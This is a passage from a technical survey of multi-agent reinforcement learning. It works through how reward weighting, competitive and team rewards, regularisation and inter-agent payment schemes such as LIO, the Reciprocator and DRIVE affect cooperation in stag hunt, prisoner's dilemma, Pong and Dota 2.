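Two theorems about the matrix stag hunt show why randomizing rewards can beat restarting. Let $\epsilon$ be what an agent gains by joining a partner's hunt divided by what it loses by hunting alone. From a random start, ordinary policy gradients reach the joint hunt with probability at most $(2\epsilon + \epsilon^2)/(1 + 2\epsilon + \epsilon^2)$. In the stag hunt used here, $\epsilon$ is one third, so the bound is 44%, and the actual probability is 12.5%. The bound falls below 2% if an agent gets 4 for a joint hunt, 3 for deserting a hunting partner, 1 for joint foraging and −100 for hunting alone. With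 random rewards, the chance that none of $N$ pairs finds the joint hunt is at most $0.6^N$, whatever the original payoffs, so ten pairs are enough for a success rate above 99%.

A search that samples reward functions might draw equal weighting. Tang and colleagues report that equal weighting alone was not sufficient in their more complex games, which is the argument for trying many modifications instead of one.

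A temporary change to the rewards can determine which equilibrium of the original game the agents reach, but it cannot add a new one, so it cannot produce lasting cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Once the original rewards return, the gradient is $-1$ again and the agents unlearn their cooperation. For a sigmoid policy the slope is $-p(1-p)$, which is only about −0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so cooperation might look stable if further training is short.

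As for disclosure, the designer needs control over all agents' rewards during the search and needs to see their original rewards for the scoring. The agents need no information about each other's rewards at any point. (Other methods also randomise the weights but show them to the agents, and OpenAI changed the weight gradually while training its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five.)

### Training several degrees of cooperation

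A fixed weight commits an agent to one way of behaving before it knows which agents it will face. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) use different weights to prepare a range of policies, and the agent chooses among them during play.

They train only the two extremes, a defecting policy with $w = 0$ and a cooperative one with $w = 1$. To get intermediate levels of cooperation, they mix the policies' action probabilities, taking a proportion $k$ from the cooperative policy and $1 - k$ from the defecting one. They might avoid intermediate weights because, in the running example, every weight below one third leads to full defection and every weight above it to full cooperation, so no choice of $w$ reliably trains an agent that cooperates 40% of the time. Mixing with $k = 0.4$ produces such an agent directly. In larger games, $k$ only ranks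 the policies by how cooperative they are, so a policy with $k = 0.6$ is not necessarily twice as cooperative as one with $k = 0.3$.

The next component is a detector, a recurrent neural network that estimates how cooperative a player is from a sequence of game states. Wang and colleagues train it on recorded games between policies of known type. During play, the agent follows a variant of tit-for-tat: it keeps estimating its opponent's degree of cooperation and responds with a slightly higher one. Two such agents can lead each other from defection to cooperation in small steps. Against a committed defector, the agent loses only the small extra amount it offers. In the running example, if it cooperates 10% of the time, it loses 0.1 a round compared with defecting, while an unconditional cooperator loses 1.

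In two grid games about collecting fruit, Wang and colleagues report that their agent cooperated with copies of itself and avoided exploitation by opponents that defected. Training the cooperative policy requires both players' rewards, and training the detector requires labeled games. During play, the agent uses only the visible course of the game, not the opponent's rewards or actions. Its protection against exploitation therefore depends on the accuracy of the detector, which learned from the designer's own policies and may misjudge an opponent that behaves unlike any of them.

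## Rewarding agents for beating others

The formula used to make agents cooperate makes them compete when the weight is negative. With $r_1' = r_1 + w\,r_2$ and $w$ below zero, agent 1 loses training reward whenever agent 2 gains, so it learns to accept a loss if agent 2 loses enough. At $w = -1/2$, giving up 1 unit of reward is worthwhile for agent 1 if agent 2 loses more than 2 as a result.

A common version is the relative reward, which is an agent's own reward minus the average of the others'. For two agents this is $w = -1$. For $n$ agents it puts a weight of $-1/(n-1)$ on each of the others, and the modified rewards always add up to zero. The designer has then made the game zero-sum, whatever it was before. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking*, use an adjustable form, $(1-\alpha)$ times the agent's own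 reward minus $\alpha$ times the others' average. This corresponds to a weight of $-\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ on that average, so $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the relative reward at half its size. (The paper describes agents with $\alpha$ above one half as caring more about their own rewards, but by the formula they care less.)

Other researchers express the weight as an angle $\theta$, called social value orientation. The agent's own outcome counts $\cos\theta$ and the other's counts $\sin\theta$, so $w = \tan\theta$. In *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024), competitive behaviour runs from selfish at 0° to purely competitive at −90°. At −90° the agent ignores its own outcome and only tries to worsen the other's, which no finite $w$ can express. However, that paper concentrates on agents that help each other, and *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement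 learning* (2020) tests only angles from 0° to 90°, so neither gives evidence about rivals.

### Rivals in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the running example, the gradient is $3w - 1$, which is $-4$ at $w = -1$, compared with $-1$ for a selfish agent. Two agents that start at a cooperation probability of 0.9 and use a step size of 0.1 now reach full defection in three steps instead of nine. The outcome is the same because selfish agents already learn to defect without access to each other's rewards. The training curve is even less informative than before, because agent 1's modified reward, $4(q - p)$, stays at zero as $p$ and $q$ fall at the same rate, while both agents' original rewards drop as far as those of selfish agents.

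Cooperating changes an agent's relative reward less in larger groups. If it lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the others' rewards by 3 in total, the gradient is $-1 - 3/(n-1)$. This is $-4$ for two agents but only $-1.33$ for ten, because each agent has less effect on the others' average reward.

Rivalry does more damage in the stag hunt, where selfish agents could have cooperated. The payoffs are again 2 each for a joint hunt, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone. If agent 1 hunts with a partner that hunts, its modified reward is $2 + 2w$. If it deserts, it gets $1 - 2w$, because the partner's loss of 2 now counts in its favour. Hunting is at least as good only if

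$$2 + 2w \ge 1 - 2w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w \ge -\tfrac14.$$

Joint hunting is no longer an equilibrium when the weight on the partner's reward is below $-1/4$. Like the threshold for cooperation, this threshold is a ratio. Deserting lowers the deserter's reward by 1 and the partner's by 4, so an agent deserts once it values each unit its partner loses at more than a quarter of a unit of its own reward. The larger the penalty for hunting alone, the less rivalry is needed to rule out the joint hunt. With the payoffs that Tang and colleagues considered (4 for a joint hunt, 3 for deserting and −100 for hunting alone), the threshold is $-1/104$, so a weight of −0.01 is enough.

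Even above the threshold, a negative weight makes the joint hunt harder to reach. The gradient is $4(1+w)q - 3$, so the agent learns to hunt only if its partner hunts with a probability above $0.75/(1+w)$. For two agents with the same weight and small, equal steps, this gives:

| Weight $w$ | Partner must hunt with probability above | Starting points that lead to the joint hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
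| −0.1 | 0.83 | 5.6% |
| −0.2 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| −0.25 | 1 | none |

When $w$ is between $-1$ and $-1/4$, the modified game is a prisoner's dilemma. At $w = -1/2$, an agent gets 2 for deserting, 1 for the joint hunt, 0.5 when both forage and −2.5 for hunting alone. Both agents would get higher modified rewards from hunting together than from foraging together, but neither will hunt because each gets more by foraging whatever the other does.

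One rival is enough to cause this. If agent 1 has a weight below $-1/4$ and agent 2 is selfish, agent 1 learns to forage whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 then learns to forage because its partner does. Each ends with an original reward of 1 instead of the 2 available from hunting together, so the rival loses reward without beating its partner.

### From rivalry to cooperation in Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested nearly the whole range of weights in the video game Pong, where each agent controls a paddle and must return the ball. An agent always received −1 for missing the ball. It received $\rho$ when the other agent missed, and Tampuu and colleagues lowered $\rho$ from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.25. At $\rho = 1$ this is ordinary, zero-sum Pong, and at $\rho = -1$ both agents receive −1 whenever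 either misses.

If the penalty for missing counts as the original reward, $\rho$ is $-w$. Using the penalty alone as the original reward matters because in ordinary Pong, $r_2 = -r_1$. Adding $w\,r_2$ there only multiplies agent 1's reward by $1 - w$, so no weight below 1 changes what the agent should do.

The experiment belongs to the history of the field, and it did not use policy gradients. Each agent was an independent deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every action from the screen image so that the agent can take the action with the highest estimate. After 50 training epochs of 250,000 time steps, the agents played ten games under each scoring rule. Tampuu and colleagues counted how often the paddles hit the ball before someone missed, how often the ball bounced off a wall between hits, and how many frames passed before an agent served again:

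| $\rho$ | Equivalent $w$ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

At weights of 0.75 and 1, the agents sometimes kept the ball in play indefinitely by moving both paddles to the upper edge of the field and hitting it straight back and forth. They didn't do this in every exchange, which is why the standard deviation at $w = 1$ was 543 hits, almost as large as the average. The ten games show variation between games, not between training runs.

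Rally length alone would have been a poor measure of cooperation. Rivals at $w = -1$ had longer rallies than the mildly cooperative agents at $w = 0.5$, presumably because both kinds of agents benefit from returning the ball. Wall bounces distinguish them better, since an angled shot is harder to return.

The serving times show a side effect of the cooperative reward. With $\rho$ at zero or below, playing could only bring penalties, so the agents learned not to serve, and the game restarted only when a random action launched the ball. Tampuu and colleagues also found that their networks overestimated rewards. The expected reward for each of two equally good rivals should be about zero, but both networks predicted around 0.5 in most situations. They suggest that more accurate estimates might have produced clear cooperation at a smaller weight.

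### Alliances and teams

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that cooperation has no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game. With three or more players, however, two can gain together at the expense of a third. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies the social dilemma that then arises between the would-be allies.

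The relative reward creates such dilemmas. Suppose three agents train on it, and agents 1 and 2 can each give up 1 unit of reward to give the other 3. If both do, each gains 2 in original reward and 1 in relative reward, while agent 3's relative reward falls by 2. But an agent that helps without being helped loses 2.5 in relative reward, because it gives up 1 and raises the other agents' average by 1.5. Independent learners would therefore stop helping, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. A designer who wants agents to cooperate within a team and compete outside it needs positive weights on teammates' rewards and negative weights on opponents' rewards.

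OpenAI Five is the best-known system with such a reward. It learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the other team's base, with each player controlling a character called a hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it with PPO (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Copies of one network controlled the five heroes, with no explicit communication channel between them. Each hero on the winning team received 5 points, but a game takes about 20,000 steps, so the designers also added rewards and penalties for events during the game. For instance, a hero lost 1 point for dying and earned 0.006 for each unit of gold.

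They then changed these rewards in two ways. If $\rho_i$ is hero $i$'s individual reward, $\bar\rho$ its team's average and $\bar\rho_{\text{enemy}}$ the enemy team's average, the hero trained on

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho - \bar\rho_{\text{enemy}}.$$

The parameter $\tau$ is the *team spirit*. At 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at 1 all five receive the team's average. It corresponds to the following weights, relative to the hero's own reward:

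| Team spirit $\tau$ | Weight on each teammate | Weight on each enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Subtracting the enemy's average makes the ten rewards add up to zero. When OpenAI (2018) announced the system, it said this was to keep the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". Only one team can win at Dota 2, but both can collect gold, so without the subtraction two teams might have earned plenty of reward by leaving each other alone. The subtraction also rewards defence, since preventing an enemy's gain counts as much as making an equal gain for the team.

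Team spirit addresses the credit assignment problem that shared rewards create. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted $\tau = 1$ because the goal was for the whole team to succeed, but a low $\tau$ early in training reduces gradient variance while each hero learns basic skills. They raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 over the main training run, whereas the version announced in 2018 went from 0 to 1. In a second run from scratch, called Rerun, they began raising $\tau$ from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days. Rerun matched the original system's skill before $\tau$ reached its planned final value of 1.

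A separate test partly supports the schedule. It compared fixed values of $\tau$ in early training, measuring skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. Agents learned fastest with no team spirit ($\tau = 0$) up to a skill of about 125, and with $\tau = 0.5$ at 150 and 175. The test stopped long before agents reached late-training skill levels, so the claim that $\tau = 1$ is best late in training remains a hypothesis.

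Berner and colleagues also tried randomly assigning each training game one of four values of $\tau$ and including it in the agents' observations, hoping to encourage both selfish and selfless play. They soon dropped this because it didn't seem to help.

In Rerun, the agents' skill fell as they began to use the Divine Rapier, an item that drops to the ground when its owner dies and can then go to an ally or an enemy. This did not happen in the original run, and Berner and colleagues suspect the reason is that team spirit had already reached 1 when they added the item there. A valuable item that changes hands may make individual rewards too variable for the critic to predict.

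*An Improved Multi-Agent Algorithm for Cooperative and Competitive Environments* (Qi, Mao and Tan, 2024) modifies MADDPG to encourage teamwork without giving any agent its teammates' rewards. Whenever more than $L$ members of a team receive a positive reward at the same step, the critic's training target multiplies each member's own reward by $\phi$. The paper sets $L = 1$ and $\phi = 2$, so the target doubles every member's reward when at least two of them receive a positive one.

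They tested it in a chase game with four red agents pursuing two green ones around three obstacles. Over 25,000 episodes, the red team and each of its agents earned more than under ordinary MADDPG, while the green team earned about the same. The evidence is thin, because the paper shows these results only as curves, without error bars or the number of training runs. The paper also doesn't compare the method with doubling the red team's rewards all the time, which would show whether detecting cooperation matters.

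The rule can increase rewards even when agents do not cooperate. In the running example, it would double the rewards for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, but also those for mutual defection from 1 to 2, because both agents receive a positive reward there too. An agent would then learn to cooperate if its partner cooperated more than half the time and to defect otherwise. Because the rule multiplies each agent's own reward, a teammate that helped but earned zero would still get nothing, and one that sacrificed itself would have its penalty doubled. Team spirit would give both of them a share of the team's gain.

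### Why zero-sum learners can go round in circles

Competition can also prevent learning from settling down. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, and agent 2 gets the opposite. If $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities of showing heads, the gradients are

$$4q - 2 \ \text{ for agent 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 - 4p \ \text{ for agent 2}.$$

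The only equilibrium is for both agents to play heads half the time. If agent 2 plays heads a little more often than that, agent 1 moves toward heads to match it. Once agent 1 favours heads, agent 2 moves toward tails, agent 1 follows, and the cycle repeats. Singh and colleagues show that with infinitely small steps, the agents' strategies circle the equilibrium forever and only their average payoffs converge.

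With steps of ordinary size, the pair moves outward because each simultaneous step follows the tangent of the circle and ends slightly outside it. At a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 16% per step. Starting at $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, one agent always plays the same side after only 24 steps, so the other can beat it every round.

A zero-sum reward doesn't always cause cycling. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both become zero-sum at $w = -1$, but in both the agents go straight to a corner. This happens in any two-action game where the agents have identical roles, because subtracting the other agent's reward makes each agent's gradient independent of the other's action. Cycling requires different roles, as in matching pennies, or more than two actions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

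Averaging the policies over time would solve the problem in a small game. But as Savcı (2026) points out in *GARIP*, designers who train neural networks keep the last network rather than an average, so the last one has to be good. The usual remedy is to pull each policy toward a reference policy. In matching pennies, suppose each agent takes its current probability minus one half and subtracts the result from its gradient. At the same step size of 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium now shrinks by 3% per step, and the policies spiral inward.

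The designer can put this pull into the reward. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) gives the formula for Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. Leaving out the notation for game states, agent 1's reward becomes

$$r_1 - \eta \log\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\pi_1^{M}(a_1)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\pi_2^{M}(a_2)},$$

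where $\pi^M$ is the reference policy and $\eta$ the strength of the pull. Agent 1 pays for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and it receives what agent 2 pays, so the game stays zero-sum. Computing this reward requires the other agent's policy during training, but no further information about its reward, which in a two-player zero-sum game is always minus agent 1's own.

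Pulling toward one half does no harm in matching pennies, where the equilibrium is an even split, but in other games a fixed reference shifts the result. According to *The Harder Path* (2026), a stronger pull makes learning converge faster, but to a slightly different equilibrium. R-NaD avoids the shift by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent, which keeps its reference fixed, is guaranteed only to reach an equilibrium in which the agents still make some mistakes.

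A moving reference can become outdated, however, and pull the policy back toward one that an opponent can exploit. In a single-author preprint, Savcı compared two ways of updating the reference, periodic replacement and a running average of past policies, at settings where the two references were equally old on average. Learning collapsed in 10 of 40 runs with periodic replacement and in none with the running average. More frequent replacement removes the difference, and the methods tied at their best settings, so the result is mainly useful for choosing default settings.

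Simple methods seem to be enough in practice. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, carried out more than 7,000 training runs on five large games with hidden information and found that more elaborate algorithms designed for such games did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO. *EMAgnet* (2026) notes that these policy-gradient methods included a strong pull toward uniformly random play. Theoretical guarantees are more limited. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, give the first convergence proof for a policy-gradient method in two-player zero-sum games of this kind, but it guarantees only that the best policy found during training approaches a regularised equilibrium, not that the last one does.

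A related danger is that an agent forgets how to beat strategies that its latest version has stopped using. To prevent this, OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones.

### When rivalry is worth its cost

A competitive reward is the obvious choice when the designer wants a strong opponent. When two copies of a learner compete, each always faces an opponent of about its own level, so the task gets harder as they improve. After ten months of such training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although 29 teams beat it.

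Rivalry is also useful for testing. The designer freezes a trained policy and trains a new agent, the tester, against it to see how badly an opponent can hurt it. The tester's weight determines which weaknesses it can find. If the trained agent always hunts the stag, a selfish tester learns to hunt with it, so the agent gets 2 and looks safe. A tester with a weight of −1 learns to desert it, and the agent gets −2. A rival also finds attacks that a selfish tester misses because they would lower the tester's own reward. The designer can run this test without changing the reward of the agent that will be deployed.

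Outside such uses, the drawback is lower social welfare, except when the original rewards already add up to zero. In the stag hunt, rivalry reduces the total reward from 4 to 2, and where agents can give up reward to harm each other, it can push the total below what selfish agents would get. A firm may still profit from a competitive reward, but only if its competitors know about the reward and back down, and the gain comes partly at their expense.

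## Letting agents pay or repay one another

So far the designer has chosen the weights and changed each agent's training to match, which is difficult when the agents have different owners. The agents could instead change one another's rewards while they learn. The designer then supplies only a channel, such as a way for one agent to send another a number that the recipient's training adds to its reward. The agents have to learn how much to send and for what.

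### How large a payment has to be

Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount $\eta_C$ whenever agent 2 cooperates and $\eta_D$ whenever it defects. In the running example, agent 2's expected reward becomes

$$1 - q + 3p + \eta_C\,q + \eta_D\,(1-q),$$

and its gradient with respect to $q$ is $\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate if agent 1 pays it over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. Equal payments for both actions leave the gradient at $-1$, however large they are.

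Agent 2's cooperation is worth 3 to agent 1, so any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off than mutual defection, which gives each of them 1. If agent 1 pays 1.1 for cooperation and always defects itself, it keeps $4 - 1.1 = 2.9$ and agent 2 gets 1.1. If agent 2 also pays 1.1 for cooperation, both learn to cooperate, the payments cancel, and each gets 3. These payments depend on what the recipient has just done, unlike the fixed shares transferred by Willis and colleagues' contracts.

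### Learning what to pay

It might seem enough to give each agent an extra action, "pay", and let it learn when to use it. The trouble is timing. Policy gradients credit an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, whereas a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, get around this by having the payer differentiate through the recipient's learning step. Their method, LIO, repeats the following steps:

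1. The agents play an episode. Each has an *incentive function*, a neural network separate from its policy, which takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a payment to each of them, between zero and a fixed cap.
2. Each recipient makes an ordinary policy-gradient update on its own reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
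4. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to increase its own original reward in the new episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the old one.

With two agents, the gradient in the last step, leaving out the cost, is

$$\nabla_{\eta} J_1 = \big(\nabla_{\eta}\,\hat\theta_2\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta_2} J_1,$$

where $\eta$ is the parameters of agent 1's incentive function, $\hat\theta_2$ is agent 2's policy after its update, and $J_1$ is agent 1's expected original return. The factor $\nabla_{\eta}\,\hat\theta_2$ measures how different payments would have changed agent 2's step, and $\nabla_{\hat\theta_2} J_1$ measures how much agent 2's new policy matters to agent 1. With more recipients, the payer adds up one such product for each.

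In the running example, with a step size of 0.1, agent 2 moves to $\hat q = q + 0.1(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1)$, and agent 1's expected reward is then $1 - p + 3\hat q$. Each extra unit of $\eta_C$ raises that reward by $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, and each extra unit of $\eta_D$ lowers it by 0.3. Agent 1 therefore learns to pay more for cooperation and less for defection.

The payments take time to become large enough. Suppose agent 1 starts by paying 1.5 for either action and also adjusts its payments with a step size of 0.1, while agent 2 starts out cooperating with probability 0.9. The gap between the two payments grows by 0.06 a step, so it takes 17 steps to exceed 1. By then agent 2's probability of cooperating has fallen to 0.016. It then rises, reaching 1 after 36 steps. If it had fallen to zero, agent 2 would never have collected the payment for cooperating and could not have learned from it.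 Yang and colleagues guard against this by making every agent choose random actions at some minimum rate.

Two LIO agents provably converge to mutual cooperation in a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this version, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The policies in the proof ignore earlier moves, so reciprocity plays no part. The proof uses the calculation above, in which the gap between the payments grows at a constant rate and so eventually exceeds the reward an agent loses by cooperating.

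The proof leaves out the cost of paying, so nothing stops the payments from growing. In the running example, an agent that defects and pays 3 for its partner's cooperation keeps $4 - 3 = 1$, no more than under mutual defection. If the cost is added at full weight, the gradient becomes $0.3 - q$, because the derivative of agent 1's total payment with respect to $\eta_C$ is $q$. Agent 1 then starts to cut its payment once agent 2 cooperates more than 30% of the time, because the gradient sets a whole episode's payments against the benefit of a single learning step. Yang and colleagues report that too large a cost weight drives payments to zero before they have any effect. They found that weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, and in the prisoner's dilemma they set the weight to zero.

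### What LIO agents learned

In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LIO agents came close to mutual cooperation, as the proof predicts. When Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with a plain policy-gradient learner, the plain learner cooperated, but the LIO agent defected because nobody was paying it and its own gradient stayed at $-1$. The pair's joint reward was about $-3$, between the $-2$ of mutual cooperation and the $-4$ of mutual defection.

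The Escape Room game needs agents to take different roles. Each agent can stay put, go to a lever or go to a door. Leaving through the door earns 10, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull the lever, and any other move carries a penalty of 1. The best possible total is 9 for two agents (one at the lever) and 8 for three agents (two at the lever). Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to both totals, while plain policy-gradient agents ended with negative totals. Agents with an extra "pay" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. The LIO agents that ended up at the door rewarded the others for pulling the lever and received almost nothing back.

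The same division of labour appeared in a simplified version of the river-cleaning game. One LIO agent cleaned, and the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Over five runs, the two together collected almost as much as a centralised learner trained on the joint reward. Selfish actor-critic agents learned to clean too, but then competed for the apples.

Yang and colleagues also tested the apple collector's incentive function against scripted partners. Early in training, it rewarded a partner that removed waste much more than one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses as well. They suggest that this happened because the collector's actual partner had stopped missing, so the function was no longer trained on misses. An incentive function can therefore become inaccurate for behaviour that its partner has stopped, which matters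 if the partner later changes.

### Repaying through ordinary actions

LIO needs a payment channel, which an agent from another developer may not have. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) proposes an agent called the Reciprocator, which repays others through its normal actions. The designer adds a term to the Reciprocator's reward and leaves its partner's reward unchanged.

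The term depends on how much each agent's action affects the other's expected return. Agent 2's influence on agent 1 is agent 1's expected return given both actions, minus the average of that return over agent 2's policy. Counting only the current round of the running example, this is $3(1-q)$ when agent 2 cooperates and $-3q$ when it defects. If both agents cooperate half the time, cooperating has an influence of $+1.5$ and defecting has an influence of $-1.5$.

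The Reciprocator, here agent 1, keeps a running *influence balance*, which is what agent 2 has done for it minus what it has done for agent 2:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + I_{2\to 1} - I_{1\to 2}.$$

Agent 1's *reciprocal reward* in each round is $B_{t-1} \cdot I_{1\to 2}$, the earlier balance times its current influence on agent 2. Agent 1 therefore earns extra reward for helping agent 2 when the balance is positive and for harming agent 2 when it is negative.

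Suppose agent 2 cooperates in the opening round while agent 1 defects. The balance is then $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$. In the next round, agent 1's reciprocal reward is $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$ for cooperating and $-4.5$ for defecting, which outweighs the 1 it gives up by cooperating. If agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects in that round, the balance returns to zero. If both defect from the start, the balance stays at zero, so the term rewards repayment rather than cooperation in itself. Cooperating leads to better rewards for agent 2 later in the episode, which its ordinary policy gradient takes into account.

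Zhou and colleagues tested this in Foerster and colleagues' version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma ($-1$ each for mutual cooperation, $-2$ each for mutual defection). They included LOLA and MFOS (model-free opponent shaping), which learns how to influence an opponent by watching it go through training many times. The table gives each agent's average reward against two kinds of partner:

| Agent | Against a selfish learner | Against a Reciprocator |
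|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.08 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −0.98 |

A selfish learner earned $-1.98$ against another selfish learner but $-1.06$ against a Reciprocator, which is close to the reward for mutual cooperation. MFOS exploited the selfish learner, which earned only $-1.88$ against MFOS, but gained little from the Reciprocator.

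These figures come from agents that differentiated the exact expected return. When the agents learned from sampled play, the Reciprocator still influenced its selfish partner, but its own cooperation rose and fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the method measures influence. As the partner becomes predictable, the measured influence of its actions shrinks. In the running example, a partner that cooperates 95% of the time has an influence of only 0.15 when it cooperates. The reciprocal reward therefore fades, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner then defects more, which restores the reciprocal reward, and the cycle repeats.

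Reciprocators also played the Coins game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. An agent gains 1 for any coin it collects and loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Pairs of Reciprocators earned an average of about 8 per 32 steps. LOLA agents that estimate their opponent's policy earned about 2, but that figure comes from Foerster and colleagues' earlier experiments rather than a side-by-side test. A selfish learner facing a Reciprocator shifted toward coins of its own colour without collecting fewer coins overall. Against MFOS, the selfish learner collected far fewer because MFOS reached the coins first.

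Coins is a fairly easy test of reciprocity, because the current positions often reveal what an agent did earlier. The weight on the reciprocal reward also needs tuning. Zhou and colleagues set it by hand to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Coins.

### When the rewards change during training

A payment of 1.1 is enough in the running example because cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises that loss to 10. The game is still the same dilemma, but a payment of 1.1 no longer reverses the gradient. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* studies this problem, which could arise when a sensor degrades, demand shifts or a designer moves agents from simulation to real hardware.

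Fixed payments are the most vulnerable. In MATE, an earlier method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least 1 in the running example and at least 10 after the change. LIO can adjust its payments, but only up to its cap and only as fast as it learns.

The proposed replacement, DRIVE, calculates payments from the rewards themselves:

1. An agent whose reward was at least as good as its value estimate predicted sends that reward to its neighbours.
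2. Each neighbour subtracts the number it received from its own average reward in the current training epoch and returns the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it gets back to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it calculated.

If agent 1 keeps exploiting agent 2 in the running example, it sends 4. Agent 2's average is 0, so it returns $-4$. Agent 1 then trains on a reward of 0 and agent 2 on a reward of 4. Equal rewards produce no net change, so mutual cooperation still gives 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. Cooperating is now better by 3 whatever the other agent does. The amounts exchanged scale with the rewards, so cooperating is still better if all rewards are multiplied by ten.

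This exchange gives each agent the other's original reward, as $a = 1$ does in the weighting formula, but the swap is exact only once the exploited agent's average has fallen to 0. If both agents cooperate with probability $p$, their average is $1 + 2p$ and the gradient is $2(1-p)$. The gradient still favours cooperation, but it shrinks as the agents approach full cooperation, because an occasional defector then loses only its extra gain from defecting.

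The paper compares the methods in the prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in an apple-harvesting game with twelve, using 20 runs of 4,000 epochs each. Four schedules changed the rewards during training. One increased them steadily to five times their original size, one shrank them to about 2%, one multiplied them by ten or more in steps, and one made them rise and fall with shrinking peaks. DRIVE's cooperation barely changed under the first three schedules. It dipped under the fourth whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered. MATE matched DRIVE when the rewards stayed fixed, but lost much of its cooperation under almost every schedule. LIO maintained its performance in four-agent Coins but did worse in the other games.

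Some of these failures follow from the experiments' settings. LIO's payments were capped at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent originally loses 1 unit of reward by cooperating. The stepwise schedule raised that loss to at least 10, so LIO could never have reversed the gradient. Under the steady increase, it could no longer do so after about half the training. The inequity-averse agents gave being ahead a weight of 0.05, but this prisoner's dilemma requires a weight of more than one third even with the original rewards. With a high enough weight, inequity aversion would also survive rescaling, because it too works with differences between rewards.

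DRIVE's theoretical guarantee covers only changes that multiply every agent's reward by the same positive number or add the same constant. If only one robot's sensor fails, the agents are comparing numbers in different units, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### What each method must know

These methods differ in what an agent has to know about the others during training:

| Method | Other agent's reward | Its value estimate | Its policy | Its learning rule |
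|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIO | Yes | Only if its update uses a critic | Yes, the parameters | Yes |
| LIO, decentralised version | Yes | Only if its update uses a critic | Estimated from its actions | Assumed to be policy gradient |
| Reciprocator | Yes | No, it learns its own estimate | No, only the actions | No |
| DRIVE | Only what neighbours report | No | No | No |

The decentralised version of LIO also solved both Escape Room games, though it learned more slowly. It needs the other agents' observations as well as their rewards. The Reciprocator needs the full state of the environment and every agent's actions and rewards. In all four cases the rewards are the ones agents actually receive, so no agent has to disclose a reward function.

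For LIO, the other agent's learning rule can matter more than its reward. In the running example, agent 1's gradient of 0.3 depends on agent 2's step size but not on agent 2's own reward. Agent 1 can keep raising its payment until agent 2 responds, without calculating how much reward agent 2 loses by cooperating. In larger games, however, agent 2's reward helps agent 1 predict agent 2's policy after its next learning step.

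### Misusing the channel

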